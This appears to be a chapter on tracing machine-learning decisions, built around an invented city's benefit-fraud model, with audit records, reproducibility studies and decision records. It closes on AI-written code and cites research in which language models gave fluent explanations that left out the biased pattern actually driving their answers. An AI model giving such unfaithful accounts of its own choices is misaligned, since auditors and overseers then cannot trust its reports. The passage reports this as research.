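| Code commit | The saved version of the code that ran | a83f2e1, with no unsaved edits |
| Data hash | The fingerprint of the training data, with a snapshot | 5d07…, 4,000 past cases |
| Configuration | The settings the code reads when it starts, such as the list of inputs | A settings file in the same commit |
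| Random seed | The number that starts the computer's random number generator, which then gives the same sequence every time | 42 |
| Software versions | The exact versions of the programming language and of every library (ready-made code from elsewhere) | A file listing 143 libraries |
| Hardware | The type and number of processors | One server with a single graphics processor |
| Parent model | The earlier model, if any, from which training started | None |
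| Test results | The error counts and the individual predictions behind them | Results on 1,000 other cases |

Some of these details seem trivial until they are missing. *Automated Modernization of Machine Learning Engineering Notebooks for Reproducibility* (Jin, Wang and Nie, 2026) describes code that sorted land into seven types of forest cover, numbered 1 to 7. It worked in 2021 but now stops with an error because newer versions of one library require numbering from 0. An error like that is easy to notice, but other software details alter results without stopping the program. *Prescriptive and Descriptive Approaches to Machine-Learning Transparency* (Adkins, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2022) mentions a subtle flaw in how popular libraries resize images, which can make a model less reliable.

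In *ReproBridge*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) ask people who re-run published experiments to link each score in their table to the raw output, any code edits and the procedure that turned the output into a score. Without that procedure, a reader may have the right predictions and still not know whether "accuracy" was the average of five runs or the best of them.

Hashes identify a file more safely than names do, because somebody can reuse "version 7" or "latest" for a different file, whereas a changed file always gets a new hash. Azarang describes a system whose hashes were all correct while its release name had been wrong for twelve releases in a row. Identifying the version of a chatbot or an AI agent is harder, since a change to its written instructions or tools can alter its behaviour without changing the model file. Azarang surveyed the documentation of 47 platforms that companies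 use to deliver software and AI systems, and found none that recorded, by default, a hash covering the model version, instructions, tools and settings together. Of the 27 platforms that serve models or agents, 16 kept fixed version numbers for them, but users refer to those versions through labels that can later point to a different version.

### From a wrong decision to a line of code

In March 2026 the invented city's model gives a self-employed woman's benefit application a score of 0.61, above the 0.50 threshold for a home visit. An investigator visits and finds nothing wrong. The woman complains, and an auditor traces the score.

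1. The auditor finds her application in the decision log, an automatic record of every case the system scores. The entry contains the time, her details, the score and the hash of the model file, which begins 9c41. Ojewale and colleagues note that Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires automatic logging in high-risk systems.
2. The city's model register, a list of every model it has trained, links 9c41 to training run 212.
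3. The record of run 212 contains everything in the table above. It also shows that the program loaded 4,000 past cases but trained on only 3,690, so the auditor goes looking for the other 310.
4. The auditor retrieves the snapshot and checks that its hash begins 5d07. It includes 400 self-employed applicants, of whom caseworkers had labelled 120 (30%) as worth investigating. After the cleaning code has run on a copy, only 90 self-employed applicants remain, and 63 of those (70%) have that label.
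5. In commit a83f2e1, the auditor finds a line that deletes every case with a blank in the "monthly income" field. Self-employed people report their income by the year. Caseworkers had filled in a monthly figure mainly when something looked wrong and they had asked for bank statements. The line therefore deleted mostly self-employed people with nothing to hide, and the model learned that self-employment was a warning sign.

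At this point the auditor only suspects that the line caused the visit. To test this, the auditor removes the line, keeps everything else the same and retrains the model. If the woman's score falls below 0.50, the line probably caused the visit. The auditor should repeat the test with several seeds, because retraining can change her score somewhat by chance.

The decision log also lists everyone else model 9c41 scored, so the city can find other self-employed people it investigated needlessly. The test records show that nobody noticed the problem earlier because the same line of code had cleaned the test cases, leaving very few self-employed people on whom the model could fail.

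If the city had saved one item fewer, the auditor would have got stuck:

| Missing link | Where the trace stops |
|---|---|
| Model hash in the decision log | The city has replaced the model twice since March, and nobody can tell which version scored her. |
| Link from the model to its training run | The auditor has a file of learned parameters and several runs that could have produced it. |
| Data snapshot | The auditor knows that 310 cases disappeared, but not whose they were. The live database has changed since. |
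| Code commit | The auditor can see who is missing from the training data, but not which step removed them. |
| Configuration, seed or software versions | The auditor finds the line, but the retrained model differs from the original in other ways too, so the comparison proves little. |

The snapshot is the hardest item to keep, because benefit files are personal and the city may have to delete them after a few years. An easy precaution is to have the program count the cases in each group before and after every cleaning step and store those counts with the run. The counts would have shown a drop from 400 self-employed applicants to 90 on the day of training, and would still show it after the files were deleted.

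### Common failures and their signs

Many teams develop models in notebooks, documents that combine text, short blocks of code called cells, and the results of each cell. A user can run the cells in any order, and values stay in memory after the user deletes the cell that created them, so a notebook can display results that its visible code would not produce. The usual sign is a gap or jump in the numbers beside the cells, according to *A Systematic Literature Review of Software Engineering Research on Jupyter Notebook* (2025). Restarting the notebook and running everything from the top is a better check. In the interviews for *How Scientists Use Jupyter Notebooks* (2025), scientists did this at the end of each session, and two of them could not reproduce their own earlier work.

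Running cells out of order seldom makes a popular notebook crash, and the greater danger is that it produces a wrong answer that looks plausible. For *Are the Majority of Public Computational Notebooks Pathologically Non-Executable?*, Nguyen, Gill and Gulzar (2025) ran 42,546 popular notebooks and found only five that stopped because a cell used something that a later cell defined.

Changing data in place often produces a result that the code would not give if run once on the original data. *FlowBook* (Freund, Berger and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scientist who corrects air-pollution readings by multiplying them by 1.8 and saves the results over the originals. She then changes the factor to 1.85 and reruns the cell. A raw reading of 10 should now be 18.5, but the notebook multiplies the already corrected 18 and gets 33.3, and her chart shows unhealthy air. One can detect the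 problem when a value changes every time somebody repeats the same step, or when a stored file's hash no longer matches the one in the training record. Writing corrected values to a new column or file avoids it.

Freund and colleagues built a tool that detects such cells, and it flagged 203 of them in 61 notebooks from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. For at least 126 of the cells (62%), re-running parts of the notebook changed a visible result. The original results therefore depended on how many times, or in what order, somebody had run the code, though they were not necessarily wrong.

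An engineer who types a setting by hand when starting a run, or who edits the code and runs it without committing the edit, produces a model that matches no saved version. The problem comes to light when a colleague follows the record and gets a clearly different score or an error about a missing value. Muttakin, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research*, tried to run the code from 100 published papers. One developer failed with 37 of them, and a second developer, retrying those 37, got one to run in part by working out a missing setting. The paper also quotes a user of another project who suspected that the researchers had changed their code and never uploaded the changes. A team can prevent both problems with a launch program that saves every setting and won't start while the code contains uncommitted edits.

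Training can also be nondeterministic, meaning that the same code and data give a different model each time. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, list several causes, including the random starting values of a model's parameters, the random order in which it receives examples, and operations that processors run in parallel. Reusing a saved seed fixes the first two but not always the third. Computers round decimals, so the order in which they add numbers can slightly change the result. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Parallel processors may add numbers in a different order on each run, and the differences can grow over millions of steps.

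An auditor who gets a different score therefore has to decide whether something is wrong or the difference is chance. Wang and colleagues write the score from one run as a sum of three parts:

score = expected score + shift from doing something differently + random variation

Repeating the run gives a better estimate of the random variation but does not remove the shift caused by a wrong setting, which is the same in every run. Five people separately ran each experiment from the same commit. A published score counted as reproduced if it was within about three standard deviations of the five runs' average, or within 1% of that average if this range was wider. For example, if the five runs gave 78, 79, 80, 81 and 82, the accepted range would be roughly 75.2 to 84.8.

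Chance differences between runs were large. For 328 of the 1,029 scores that passed, the five re-runs spread over more than a tenth of the published value. A wider spread also makes the test more lenient, because it widens the accepted range.

Entanglement is harder to deal with, because even careful teams face it. A model learns from all its inputs together, so changing one can alter the effect of the others. Suppose an applicant's risk rises by 2 points for each missing document and by 1 point for each recent change of address, and people average half an address change more for each additional missing document. A model that adds up weighted inputs will learn weights of 2 and 1. If the team removes changes of address and retrains, the weight on missing documents becomes 2 + (1 × 0.5) = 2.5, although nobody changed that input. Each missing document now adds more to the score, so the old threshold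 can select different people.

Entanglement is visible when figures shift that nobody meant to change, as when the gap for parents widened after Amsterdam's reweighting. An auditor comparing two model versions that differ in three ways therefore can't tell which change caused the harm. The team has to make one change at a time and test every group after each.

The effects can also extend beyond the model, for instance if another department uses the model's scores to set its own priorities. *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) proposes recording the whole chain across connected systems, including what went into each decision and which later decisions it affected.

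### Studies that re-ran published code

Researchers have repeatedly tried to run other people's published code. According to the 2025 literature review of notebook research, an early study by Pimentel and colleagues covered more than 1.4 million notebooks. About 25% of the valid ones ran without errors, and about 5% gave identical results. *Similarity-Based Assessment of Computational Reproducibility in Jupyter Notebooks* (2025) reports that in a follow-up about two years later, trying different cell orders raised the success rate from 4.90% to 15.04%. Many of those notebooks were probably private experiments not prepared for reuse.

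Edward Raff tried to rebuild the methods of 255 machine learning papers without looking at the original code. Hicsonmez and colleagues report that he succeeded with 63.5% of them, and with 85% when the original researchers helped. The help may not explain the whole difference, because researchers with sound results may be more willing to answer questions about them.

In the newest studies, AI agents do much of the work. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, gave four agents one central result to reproduce from each of 100 papers presented at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. They compare with other recent studies as follows:

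| Study | What the researchers re-ran | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | 42,546 popular notebooks | Ran without an error | 18.5% |
| Jin and colleagues | 12,106 Kaggle notebooks | Score not detectably different from the original | 26% |
| Muttakin and colleagues | Code from 100 software engineering papers | Ran completely | 40% |
| | | Ran completely and gave the original results | 14% |
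| Wang and colleagues | 1,463 results from 36 machine learning papers | Published score within the range of five re-runs | 70.3% |
| Salunkhe and colleagues | 100 machine learning papers, best agent in each group | Reproduced the chosen result | 41% with code, data and trained model |
| | | | 27% without the trained model |
| | | | 15% without code |

The rates differ so much largely because the researchers started from different material. Wang and colleagues began with 742 highlighted papers from ICML 2026, another leading conference. They kept the 241 that had code and were not purely theoretical, drew 50 at random, and then dropped 14 whose files were unavailable or whose experiments needed too much computing power or a closed model. Their 70.3% therefore describes the better end of current practice. Even in this sample, missing files, incompatible software or faulty code blocked 12.7%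 of the results, and for another 12.5% the code ran but gave a different number.

The success rates in Salunkhe and colleagues' study reflect the agents as much as the papers. The agents were not the strongest available, and their failed attempts used on average only 29% of the computing time allowed. Success fell as less material was released, but each group contained different papers, so the missing files may not explain the whole decline.

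Missing software and data cause most notebook failures. In Nguyen and colleagues' sample, 55.2% of all notebooks stopped because of a missing library and 10.7% because of a missing data file. Only 25.8% came with a list of the software they needed. In *Containing the Reproducibility Gap*, Samuel, Mietchen and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the software for 443 biomedical research notebooks inside containers, which are sealed packages of a program and everything it needs to run. This fixed 66.7% of the earlier software failures, but 53.7% of the notebooks still produced output that matched the original poorly, mainly because of other errors and random variation.

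When Jin and colleagues rolled each notebook's libraries back to versions from the time of its publication, the success rate fell from 26% to 12%. They conclude that it is better to update the code than to recreate its original software environment. But they had to guess at that environment, because Kaggle no longer offers its own software packages from more than two years ago. The result is a good argument for saving the exact versions at the time, since reconstructing them later can work badly.

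One tool uses a language model to repair old notebooks, partly by steering their scores towards the published ones. With GPT-5.2, it made 40.1% of 8,210 failed notebooks reproducible by its developers' measure, for an average of $0.65 each. In a sample checked by hand, only 71.5% of the repairs did the same job as the original code. That may be good enough for reusing a notebook, but an auditor should not accept a repaired notebook as evidence of what the original did, since a different program can produce the same score.

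Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence that saving more details helps. They had an AI agent work out how to run each experiment and save a package containing a corrected copy of the code, the software setup, the launch commands and a guide to the choices it had made. Four models, including the one that had prepared the packages, then tried to reproduce the 1,029 results that people had already reproduced. None had access to the earlier sessions. Their average success rate was 76.4% with the original code and 92.6% with the saved package. The gap between the best and worst model shrank from 21.6 to 3.9 percentage points, so good records helped the weaker models most. Good records are probably also most useful to a new employee who inherits a system from somebody who has left.

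### Open weights and fully open projects

An outsider can trace a model only as far as its developer's releases allow. Most AI models described as "open" are open-weight models, meaning the developer has published the learned parameters, or weights. Anyone can download such a model, record its hash, test it and train it further, but they cannot find out which training examples caused an unwanted behavior. Hicsonmez and colleagues write that it is hardly possible to know from the parameters alone how the developers trained a model or on what data.

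The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a separate definition for AI in 2024. It requires enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but not always the data itself. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases and finds that none includes this "data recipe". The initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* argues that weights alone do not give people the access they need to study and modify a system.

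Mozilla describes one fully open project, in which a Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. With all three, an outsider could search the data for the source of a false statement, read the code that filtered the data, and see what the filter had removed. Few outsiders could take the last step of the trace, retraining the model without the filter, because it would require a great deal of computing power. Any outsider would also need to check separately that the published code is the code the developers ran.

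This matters to organisations that have never trained a large model. A city that builds a tool for reading benefit letters on top of an open-weight model can document its own data and code perfectly, but the "parent model" entry in its records will lead only to a file with a known hash.

Research papers are not clearly becoming more open either. Hicsonmez and colleagues examined the papers accepted at five leading conferences from 2021 to 2025 and found that the share with public code fell at all five in 2025. Papers with code had more than twice as many citations on average than those without, although better or more popular work may be more likely to come with code.

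### Kroll's case for traceability, and its limit

In *Outlining Traceability* (2021), Joshua Kroll presents traceability as a way to put accountability into practice. Many policies call for accountable computer systems without telling engineers what to build. Kroll reviewed how AI principles and policy documents from around the world describe traceability, worked out what they would require of software, and identified requirements that the available tools did not yet meet.

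Kroll mainly argues that transparency is useful when it connects a system's workings to the people and goals behind it. Publishing a file of parameters is transparent in a sense, but it doesn't help the woman in the example. Tracing her score to a line of code, and from there to the person who added it, would show her where to take her complaint. Kroll therefore holds that traceability requires more than a list of versions. It must establish how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose, in a way that explains why it behaves as it does.

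The items in the first table meet only part of that standard. If the city had saved all eight, its auditor could repeat run 212 and see the program delete the same 310 people each time, but repeating the run would not show why somebody had written the line. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes details that software can record automatically, such as inputs and user actions, from those that a person has to write down, such as the reason for a code change, given in a commit message.

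The engineer may have added the line in a hurry because blank fields made the program crash. A lawyer may have told the team not to use incomplete files. Or a manager may have known that the blanks belonged to self-employed people and decided there were too few to matter. The code, the hashes and the woman's score would be the same in all three cases, but the city would need to fix a different thing in each.

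## Recording why choices were made

The auditor in the invented city traced a needless home visit to a line of code that deleted cases, but could not tell whether the line was there because of haste, legal advice or indifference. Code rarely contains such reasons because a program runs the same way whether its settings came from a careful study or a guess. Logs tend to omit them too, because people often work out their reasons in a meeting, on the phone or in their own heads.

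### One threshold, four reasons

Suppose the city has corrected the cleaning code and retrained its model. The new program contains this line:

`threshold = 0.7`

Anyone who scores above 0.7 gets a home visit. At least four different histories could have produced the line:

| Why the team chose 0.7 | When the city should reconsider it |
|---|---|
| Inspectors can make 150 visits a month, and 0.7 keeps the number of visits below that. | When the number of inspectors or applications changes |
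| The council had ruled that no more than 3% of applicants should get a needless visit. | When the error rate rises or the council changes its limit |
| An engineer copied the number from another department's model. | Immediately, because a score of 0.7 can mean different things in different models |
| A manager wanted fewer visits before a newspaper published a critical story. | Immediately, because nobody had asked which faulty applications the city would miss |

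If the city hires more inspectors, it has good reason to lower a threshold that was based on how many visits inspectors could make, but not one that the council imposed to protect applicants. An engineer who sees only the code can't tell which kind of threshold it is.

The word "reason" can also mean three things, which an investigator needs to distinguish. The cause of a choice is what actually led the team to make it. A justification is a consideration that supports the choice, whether or not anyone thought of it at the time. An account is what someone says or writes about the choice afterwards.

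For example, the cause of a threshold of 0.7 may be that an engineer copied it from another model. The threshold also happens to keep needless visits below 3%, which is a justification for it. When a journalist asks about the number, a press officer replies that the city chose it to protect applicants. The threshold does have that benefit, but it isn't why the number was chosen. The press officer may sincerely believe this account because a colleague, when asked, came up with a sensible explanation on the spot.

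Someone deciding whether to keep the 0.7 threshold mainly needs its justification, but someone deciding whether to trust the team needs to know what led the team to choose it. A team that copied one threshold without checking it will probably copy others, and those may not work as well.

### What documents can and cannot convey

Selbst and Barocas, whom Raji and colleagues quote calling for explanations of how systems are developed, argued for such records in 2018. They observe that most attempts to explain a model describe its rules, such as which inputs raise a score. People then judge the rules by intuition, accepting those that make sense and suspecting those that seem irrelevant. But machine learning is valuable largely because it finds patterns that nobody expected, and intuition is often little help in judging them. Intuition can also mislead, because people readily invent stories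 that make a false pattern seem sensible.

Selbst and Barocas conclude that judging a model's rules requires knowing why the developers ended up with them. An evaluator needs to know what values and constraints shaped the problem, how these affected the model, and how people use its outputs in final decisions, none of which is visible in the model itself.

Selbst and Barocas illustrate the argument with an imaginary lender that uses social media data to predict who will repay a loan. The model rejects Black applicants disproportionately, and some of them sue. In court, the lead engineer can't explain how social media relates to creditworthiness, beyond saying that the data shows a relationship. If the law accepted only intuitive rules, the lender would lose at this point. Records of development might show that the team tested the model with and without the social media data, and that including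 it reduced the racial disparity. They might instead show that more intuitive inputs would have worked as well but were very expensive to measure. Selbst and Barocas do not think either reason automatically excuses the lender, and they find cost harder to assess, but they argue that a court should be able to weigh both.

The computer scientist Peter Naur doubted that documents could convey so much. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argued that programmers' main product is a "theory" of the program, by which he meant an ability as well as a set of facts. Someone with this theory can explain how each part of the program relates to the world, justify why each part is as it is, and see how best to change the program when the world changes. Naur believed that nobody could fully write this ability down, because it depends on recognising similarities between situations that no list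 of rules can capture.

Naur's main example was a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. One group had written a good compiler, and another wanted to extend it for a larger language and a different machine. The second group received the complete annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice from the original programmers. It still proposed several major additions that ignored facilities already built into the compiler and discussed at length in the documents. The original group spotted the problems instantly and suggested simple solutions. Other programmers later took over without such advice, and after about ten years their additions had made the original structure ineffective. In Naur's terms, a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the program still runs.

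Naur relied on cases he had seen or heard about first-hand, and he did not compare teams that had better and worse documents. His test was also harder than an auditor's usually is, because extending a compiler elegantly takes a broad understanding of its design. An auditor who asks whether the team tested a threshold of 0.8 needs only one fact, which a sentence can supply. Naur's argument is stronger against the belief that extensive documentation can replace the team, and it is a good reason for auditors to interview developers before they leave.

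Parnas and Clements (1986), in *A Rational Design Process*, had more faith in documents, but wanted them to describe a tidier process than the one that took place. They argued that nobody designs software by reasoning step by step from a complete set of requirements. Customers don't know exactly what they want, important details emerge during the work, and programmers have favourite ideas they want to try. Parnas and Clements recommended following the ideal process as closely as possible and then writing the documents it would have produced, because readers of software documentation want "to understand the programs, not to relive their discovery." They compared this to mathematics, where people publish a polished proof and leave out the false starts.

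This is good advice for a manual, but an auditor sometimes needs to know how the team actually reached its decision. A tidy document could list a comparison between groups among the reasons for the 0.7 threshold, even if the team made that comparison only after a complaint. Parnas and Clements also wanted teams to revise their documents after each change as if it had been part of the original design. In the invented city, that would remove any sign that the threshold was once 0.50. Medical-device makers used to keep a design history file for a different purpose. Raji and colleagues write that it had to represent the development process accurately.

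Parnas and Clements avoided part of this problem by recording every alternative they had considered, along with their reasons for considering and rejecting it. A team can go further by keeping a tidy description of the current system alongside dated records that nobody rewrites. Maintainers would mostly use the description, while auditors would mostly use the records.

They also thought, contrary to Naur, that good documents would let newcomers rely much less on existing staff. Their evidence was a requirements document for aircraft software that testers were still using years later. But a requirements document describes what software must do, so its continued use does not show that documents can convey the reasons for a design.

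The two papers agree more closely about documents written near the end of a project. Parnas and Clements called the typical fault of these documents "myopia". Late in a project, the major decisions seem obvious to the writers, who leave them out and record small details they are afraid of forgetting. A team can reduce this problem by writing down its reasons on the day it makes a decision and asking a newcomer to read them.

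### Writing a decision record

A decision record should state the choice, the reasons for it, the alternatives, and who decided. Somebody should write it when the team makes the choice. A team needs a record only when a choice affects who gets harmed or helped, would be hard to reverse, or draws an objection.

The invented city's record for its threshold might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
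| Title | Record 14: score above which an applicant gets a home visit |
| Date and status | September 14, 2026. In force. Replaces record 6, which set the threshold at 0.50. |
| Decision | Visit applicants who score above 0.70. |
| Who decided | The head of benefits, on a proposal from the analytics team |
| Why a decision was necessary | We retrained the model, and its scores no longer mean what the old scores meant. |
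| Evidence | We tried four thresholds on 2,000 applications from one ordinary month. Caseworkers had checked all of them by hand and found that 140 merited a visit. |
| Reason | Inspectors can make 150 visits a month. Of the four thresholds, 0.70 finds the most applications that merit a visit within that limit. |
| Rejected alternatives | 0.50 and 0.60 would require more visits than inspectors can make. 0.80 would miss 98 of the 140. Visiting 130 applicants at random would find only about 9. |
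| What we checked afterwards | We compared groups after choosing 0.70, so the comparison did not influence the choice. The city would needlessly visit 4.0% of self-employed applicants (8 of 200) and 2.6% of others (47 of 1,800). |
| Objections | The benefit recipients' representative preferred 0.80 because of this gap. We kept 0.70 because 8 cases are too few to show whether the gap is real. We will collect more. |
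| Assumptions | The city receives about 2,000 applications a month. With 2,400, we would flag about 156 people, too many to visit. We also assume that the caseworkers' checks were right. If they were not, every count here is unreliable. |
| When to reopen | If we flag more than 150 people in a month, if the number of inspectors changes, or if needless visits exceed 4% among the next 1,000 self-employed applicants |
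| Review | March 1, 2027, by the head of analytics |
| Links | Commit 7be04d1, training run 231, full test results |
| Writer | The head of analytics, on the day of the decision, without AI help |

The team attaches the results for all four thresholds:

| Threshold | Applicants flagged | Merited a visit | Needless visits | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 300 | 105 | 195 | 35 |
| 0.60 | 210 | 90 | 120 | 50 |
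| 0.70 | 130 | 75 | 55 | 65 |
| 0.80 | 60 | 42 | 18 | 98 |

A critic could use this record to point out that the team tried only four values, so 0.68 might have found more cases without exceeding the limit. An applicant could argue that the number of inspectors is a poor basis for deciding how many people to inconvenience. The entry on what the team checked afterwards separates the cause of the choice from a justification the team looked for later. It is probably the hardest entry to write, because it would be easy and more flattering to present the comparison between groups as a reason for the choice.

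The assumptions need the same care. *Talking About the Assumption in the Room* (Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 22 machine learning practitioners, who recorded assumptions vaguely and often dealt with them only after problems arose. The paper suggests treating an assumption as a premise in an argument and asking what conclusion it supports. An assumption like "the data is representative" is hard to act on, but the city recorded its assumption of about 2,000 applications a month along with what would happen if it was wrong, so a colleague knows what to watch for.

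Once the record exists, the commit message needs only a line such as "Set visit threshold to 0.7 for the retrained model; see decision record 14." If the city later changes the threshold, it should write a new record and mark the old one as replaced without editing its text.

Software can help keep code and records consistent. DADR (Data Analysis Decision Records) is a file format for recording the choices in a data analysis. People draft, review, and accept or reject each decision, and can later replace it with another. The project also aims to check automatically whether the code conforms to the accepted decisions. Such a check could detect that somebody had changed 0.7 to 0.65 without a new record, but it could not establish that the visit limit was the real reason for choosing 0.7.

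### How often commit messages give a reason

When a team writes no decision records, a reader usually turns to the commit messages. *What Makes a Good Commit Message?* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examined about 1,600 messages from five popular open-source Java projects. It considered a message good if it explained both what the programmer had changed and why. On average, about 44% of the messages lacked one or both. The share that lacked a reason is smaller, because the 44% includes messages that give a reason without describing the change.

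Tian and colleagues judged messages leniently. They accepted a link to a discussion elsewhere as a reason, even though links can stop working, and they did not penalise messages such as "fix typo", because the reason is obvious. They also chose busy, collaborative projects and removed messages written by bots, so ordinary projects may well do worse. An earlier study they cite, of more than 23,000 open-source projects, found that about 14% of messages were empty and only 10% contained normal descriptive sentences.

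*Rationale Dataset and Analysis for the Commit Messages of the Linux Kernel* (2024) found that commit messages for one part of Linux almost always contain a reason for the change. That part is the out-of-memory killer, which shuts programs down when a computer runs out of memory. A study of one component can't show how common this practice is, but it does show that programmers can keep it up over many changes.

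The Linux study counted a message as containing a reason if at least one sentence gave one. It also measured how much of each message consisted of reasons:

rationale density = sentences that give a reason ÷ all sentences in the message

A message with four sentences, one of which gives a reason, has a density of 0.25. *CoMRAT* (2025) describes a tool that calculates such figures for a whole project. They help find parts of the project where nobody explains anything. They would make a poor target, though, since a message like "Because the old value was wrong" has a density of 1 but explains very little.

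Studies also differ in what they count as a reason. In *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026) distinguish a change's goal, the need behind it and the alternatives. For the city's threshold, the goal might be fewer visits, the need a shortage of inspectors, and the alternatives 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. The researchers read everything connected with 63 commits from the same five Java projects. Commit messages mostly gave the goal. The need and the alternatives were more often in issues, where people report problems, or in pull requests, where programmers propose a change and colleagues discuss it.

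In one of the projects, for example, a programmer removed support for a feature called ALPN, which helps two computers agree on how to communicate. The commit message was "Dropping ALPN support". To find out why, a reader had to look at a comment in the code about a bug in Android 4.4 and at two issues describing crashes. One issue also recorded workarounds the programmers had considered. An auditor given only the code and its commit history would have missed most of this, so a request for records should also cover issues, pull requests and review comments.

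Sun and colleagues built a tool that uses a language model to collect and summarise these scattered reasons. It found 93.2% of the sentences that human readers had marked as reasons, but the readers had marked only 51.4% of the sentences it selected. Twelve Java programmers who tried the summaries found them useful for understanding unfamiliar changes. Because the software assembles each summary later from several people's remarks, auditors should trace it back to the original sentences. The tool also can't recover a reason that nobody wrote down.

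### Why people avoid recording reasons

Since about 1970, researchers have been trying to get designers to record their reasons. In one early method, the issue-based information system, people wrote down each question, the possible answers, and the arguments for and against each answer. Later researchers built software that displayed these as diagrams. Few teams adopted such tools for everyday work, and three obstacles help explain why.

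Recording the reasons for a choice interrupts the work, because people have to stop in the middle of a problem and describe thoughts that are still unclear. Documenting AI use in research raises a similar problem. *Against mandatory prompt disclosure in AI-assisted scholarship* points out that even modest use of a language model during a writing project can produce dozens of conversations and hundreds of prompts. Finding them, removing private material and putting them in order could take many hours. The article predicts that some otherwise honest researchers would omit the disclosure altogether. An organisation that demands a long record for every choice should expect some people to skip it too.

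Most of the benefit of recording a choice goes to people other than the one who writes the record. In 1988 the computer scientist Jonathan Grudin wrote that when software meant for groups fails, a common reason is that some people have to do extra work so that others can benefit. The city's head of analytics writes record 14 in September, and the first person to need it may be an auditor or a new colleague two years later.

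The people writing these records also worry about lawsuits. The city's record shows that somebody proposed 0.80, which would have meant fewer needless visits, and that the city refused. An applicant's lawyer would find that useful. Selbst and Barocas note that people suing an organisation can demand its documents and question its staff. A cautious manager may therefore prefer to discuss alternatives by phone rather than in writing.

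All three objections have fair replies, although the reply to the legal one is only partial. A team can reduce the work by writing records only for important choices and letting software fill in links and version numbers. Most entries in record 14 are a sentence or two long, and the team had to run the tests anyway.

People who write the records can benefit too if they use them during the work. Parnas and Clements consulted theirs when they wondered, sometimes only hours later, why they had done something. Programmers who work with AI agents have another reason to keep records, because an agent starts each new session without information from the last one unless somebody supplies it. Davidson (2026) recommends decision records for this purpose in *Coding Agents Love Decision Records*.

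Having no record is also risky in a lawsuit. A lawyer can still question the engineer, who will do badly if the only answer is that the data showed a relationship. In Selbst and Barocas's example, the records are the lender's best defence. But records mainly help organisations that had good reasons for their choices. A record of a bad reason can still lose the organisation a case, so the public may have an interest in that record existing even when the organisation doesn't. Selbst and Barocas therefore consider laws that require documentation, including ones that let organisations keep it private until a regulator or court needs it.

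Even when people still write records, legal caution can make them useless. The signs are fairly easy to recognise. Every record lists several advantages and no disadvantages, none mentions an objection, the rejected alternatives are obviously absurd, and the dates cluster just before an audit.

### Projects that published their reasoning

A few AI developers have published notes they wrote while building a model. When Meta released the language model OPT-175B in 2022, it also published the engineers' logbook. Training took about two months. According to Meta's paper on the model, hardware failures contributed to at least 35 manual restarts. When training became unstable, the engineers lowered the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, and restarted from an earlier saved version.

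The logbook shows engineers responding to problems before they knew how the run would end. Its dated notes make clear that they changed the learning rate to fix problems, whereas a table of settings would make the changes look planned. Other teams could learn from the failed attempts as well as the successful ones. But the engineers wrote mostly to keep the run going and to inform the next shift, so the notes are much less helpful on matters that were already settled, such as why Meta wanted a model of this size or why it considered the data suitable.

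The Marin project, which researchers at Stanford University launched in 2025, develops language models in public. A researcher who wants to run an experiment first opens a public issue that describes the question and the expected result, then submits the code for others to discuss. The results appear publicly as the experiment runs. Because the prediction is dated before the result, readers can check whether the researcher expected the result. They can also find failed experiments, which a published paper would probably omit.

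Even this much openness can't reveal an assumption that nobody on the team has noticed. According to Marin's account of training its 32-billion-parameter model, the team discovered late in training that its shuffling method did not mix the data thoroughly enough. Anyone reading the project's notes before then could have learned which method the team used, but would have found no warning about it because the team thought it worked. Decision records have the same weakness, since people write them about choices they know they are making.

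Assumptions can also be so common in a field that nobody thinks to defend them. *Do Datasets Have Politics?* (Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna, 2021) studied the documentation of 113 datasets for computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images. It found that dataset creators valued impartiality over acknowledging their own point of view, and usually wrote more about their models than about their work on the data. The paper argues that leaving choices about the data out of the documentation makes them seem unimportant or even unconscious. Readers are then more likely to see the dataset as a natural reflection of the world than as the product of one group's decisions.

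Outsiders have a better chance of noticing these assumptions. Mothilal and colleagues give the example of a developer who excludes certain sources of text from a model's training data, and a safety expert who works out what the developer must have assumed. The expert should record this as an inference, because the developer may never have held that assumption and may have excluded the sources only because the files wouldn't open.

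### Reasons behind code written by AI agents

All of this becomes harder when an AI agent writes the code. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes moving Bun, a program for running JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Anthropic's Claude, supervised by one engineer, converted about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days. Over ten-hour days, that is about 80 lines a minute, far too fast for anyone to read and understand each line.

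When an agent translates a program into another language, the people involved can still say why they wanted to change languages, what instructions they gave, and which tests the new program had to pass. A particular line is often there because the old version did the same thing, and the programmer who wrote the old version may remember why. Translation is therefore an easy case. When the agent has to design something new, because the two languages work differently or because there is no earlier version, there may never have been a human reason for the details.

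Naur would have said that such code lacks a theory from the start, because he thought that only people could hold one. But his tests were practical. Someone who holds the theory of a program can explain it, justify its parts and modify it well. An agent that did all three would meet much of his standard. An auditor, though, would still have to distinguish a good explanation of the code from a true report of how it came about.

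Suppose the auditor asks an agent why it chose the city's threshold. In a new session, the agent has no memory of making the choice, so it reads the code and works out a plausible reason, much as a stranger would. In the original session, it can refer back to its earlier work, but it still writes a new explanation, which may leave out what influenced the choice.

A language model can explain its choice fluently and still omit the real cause. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions, preceded by worked examples in which the correct answer was always "(A)". The models became more likely to choose (A), but their step-by-step explanations almost never mentioned the pattern and gave other sensible-sounding reasons instead. Those models are now old, and the result does not show how often current agents do the same.

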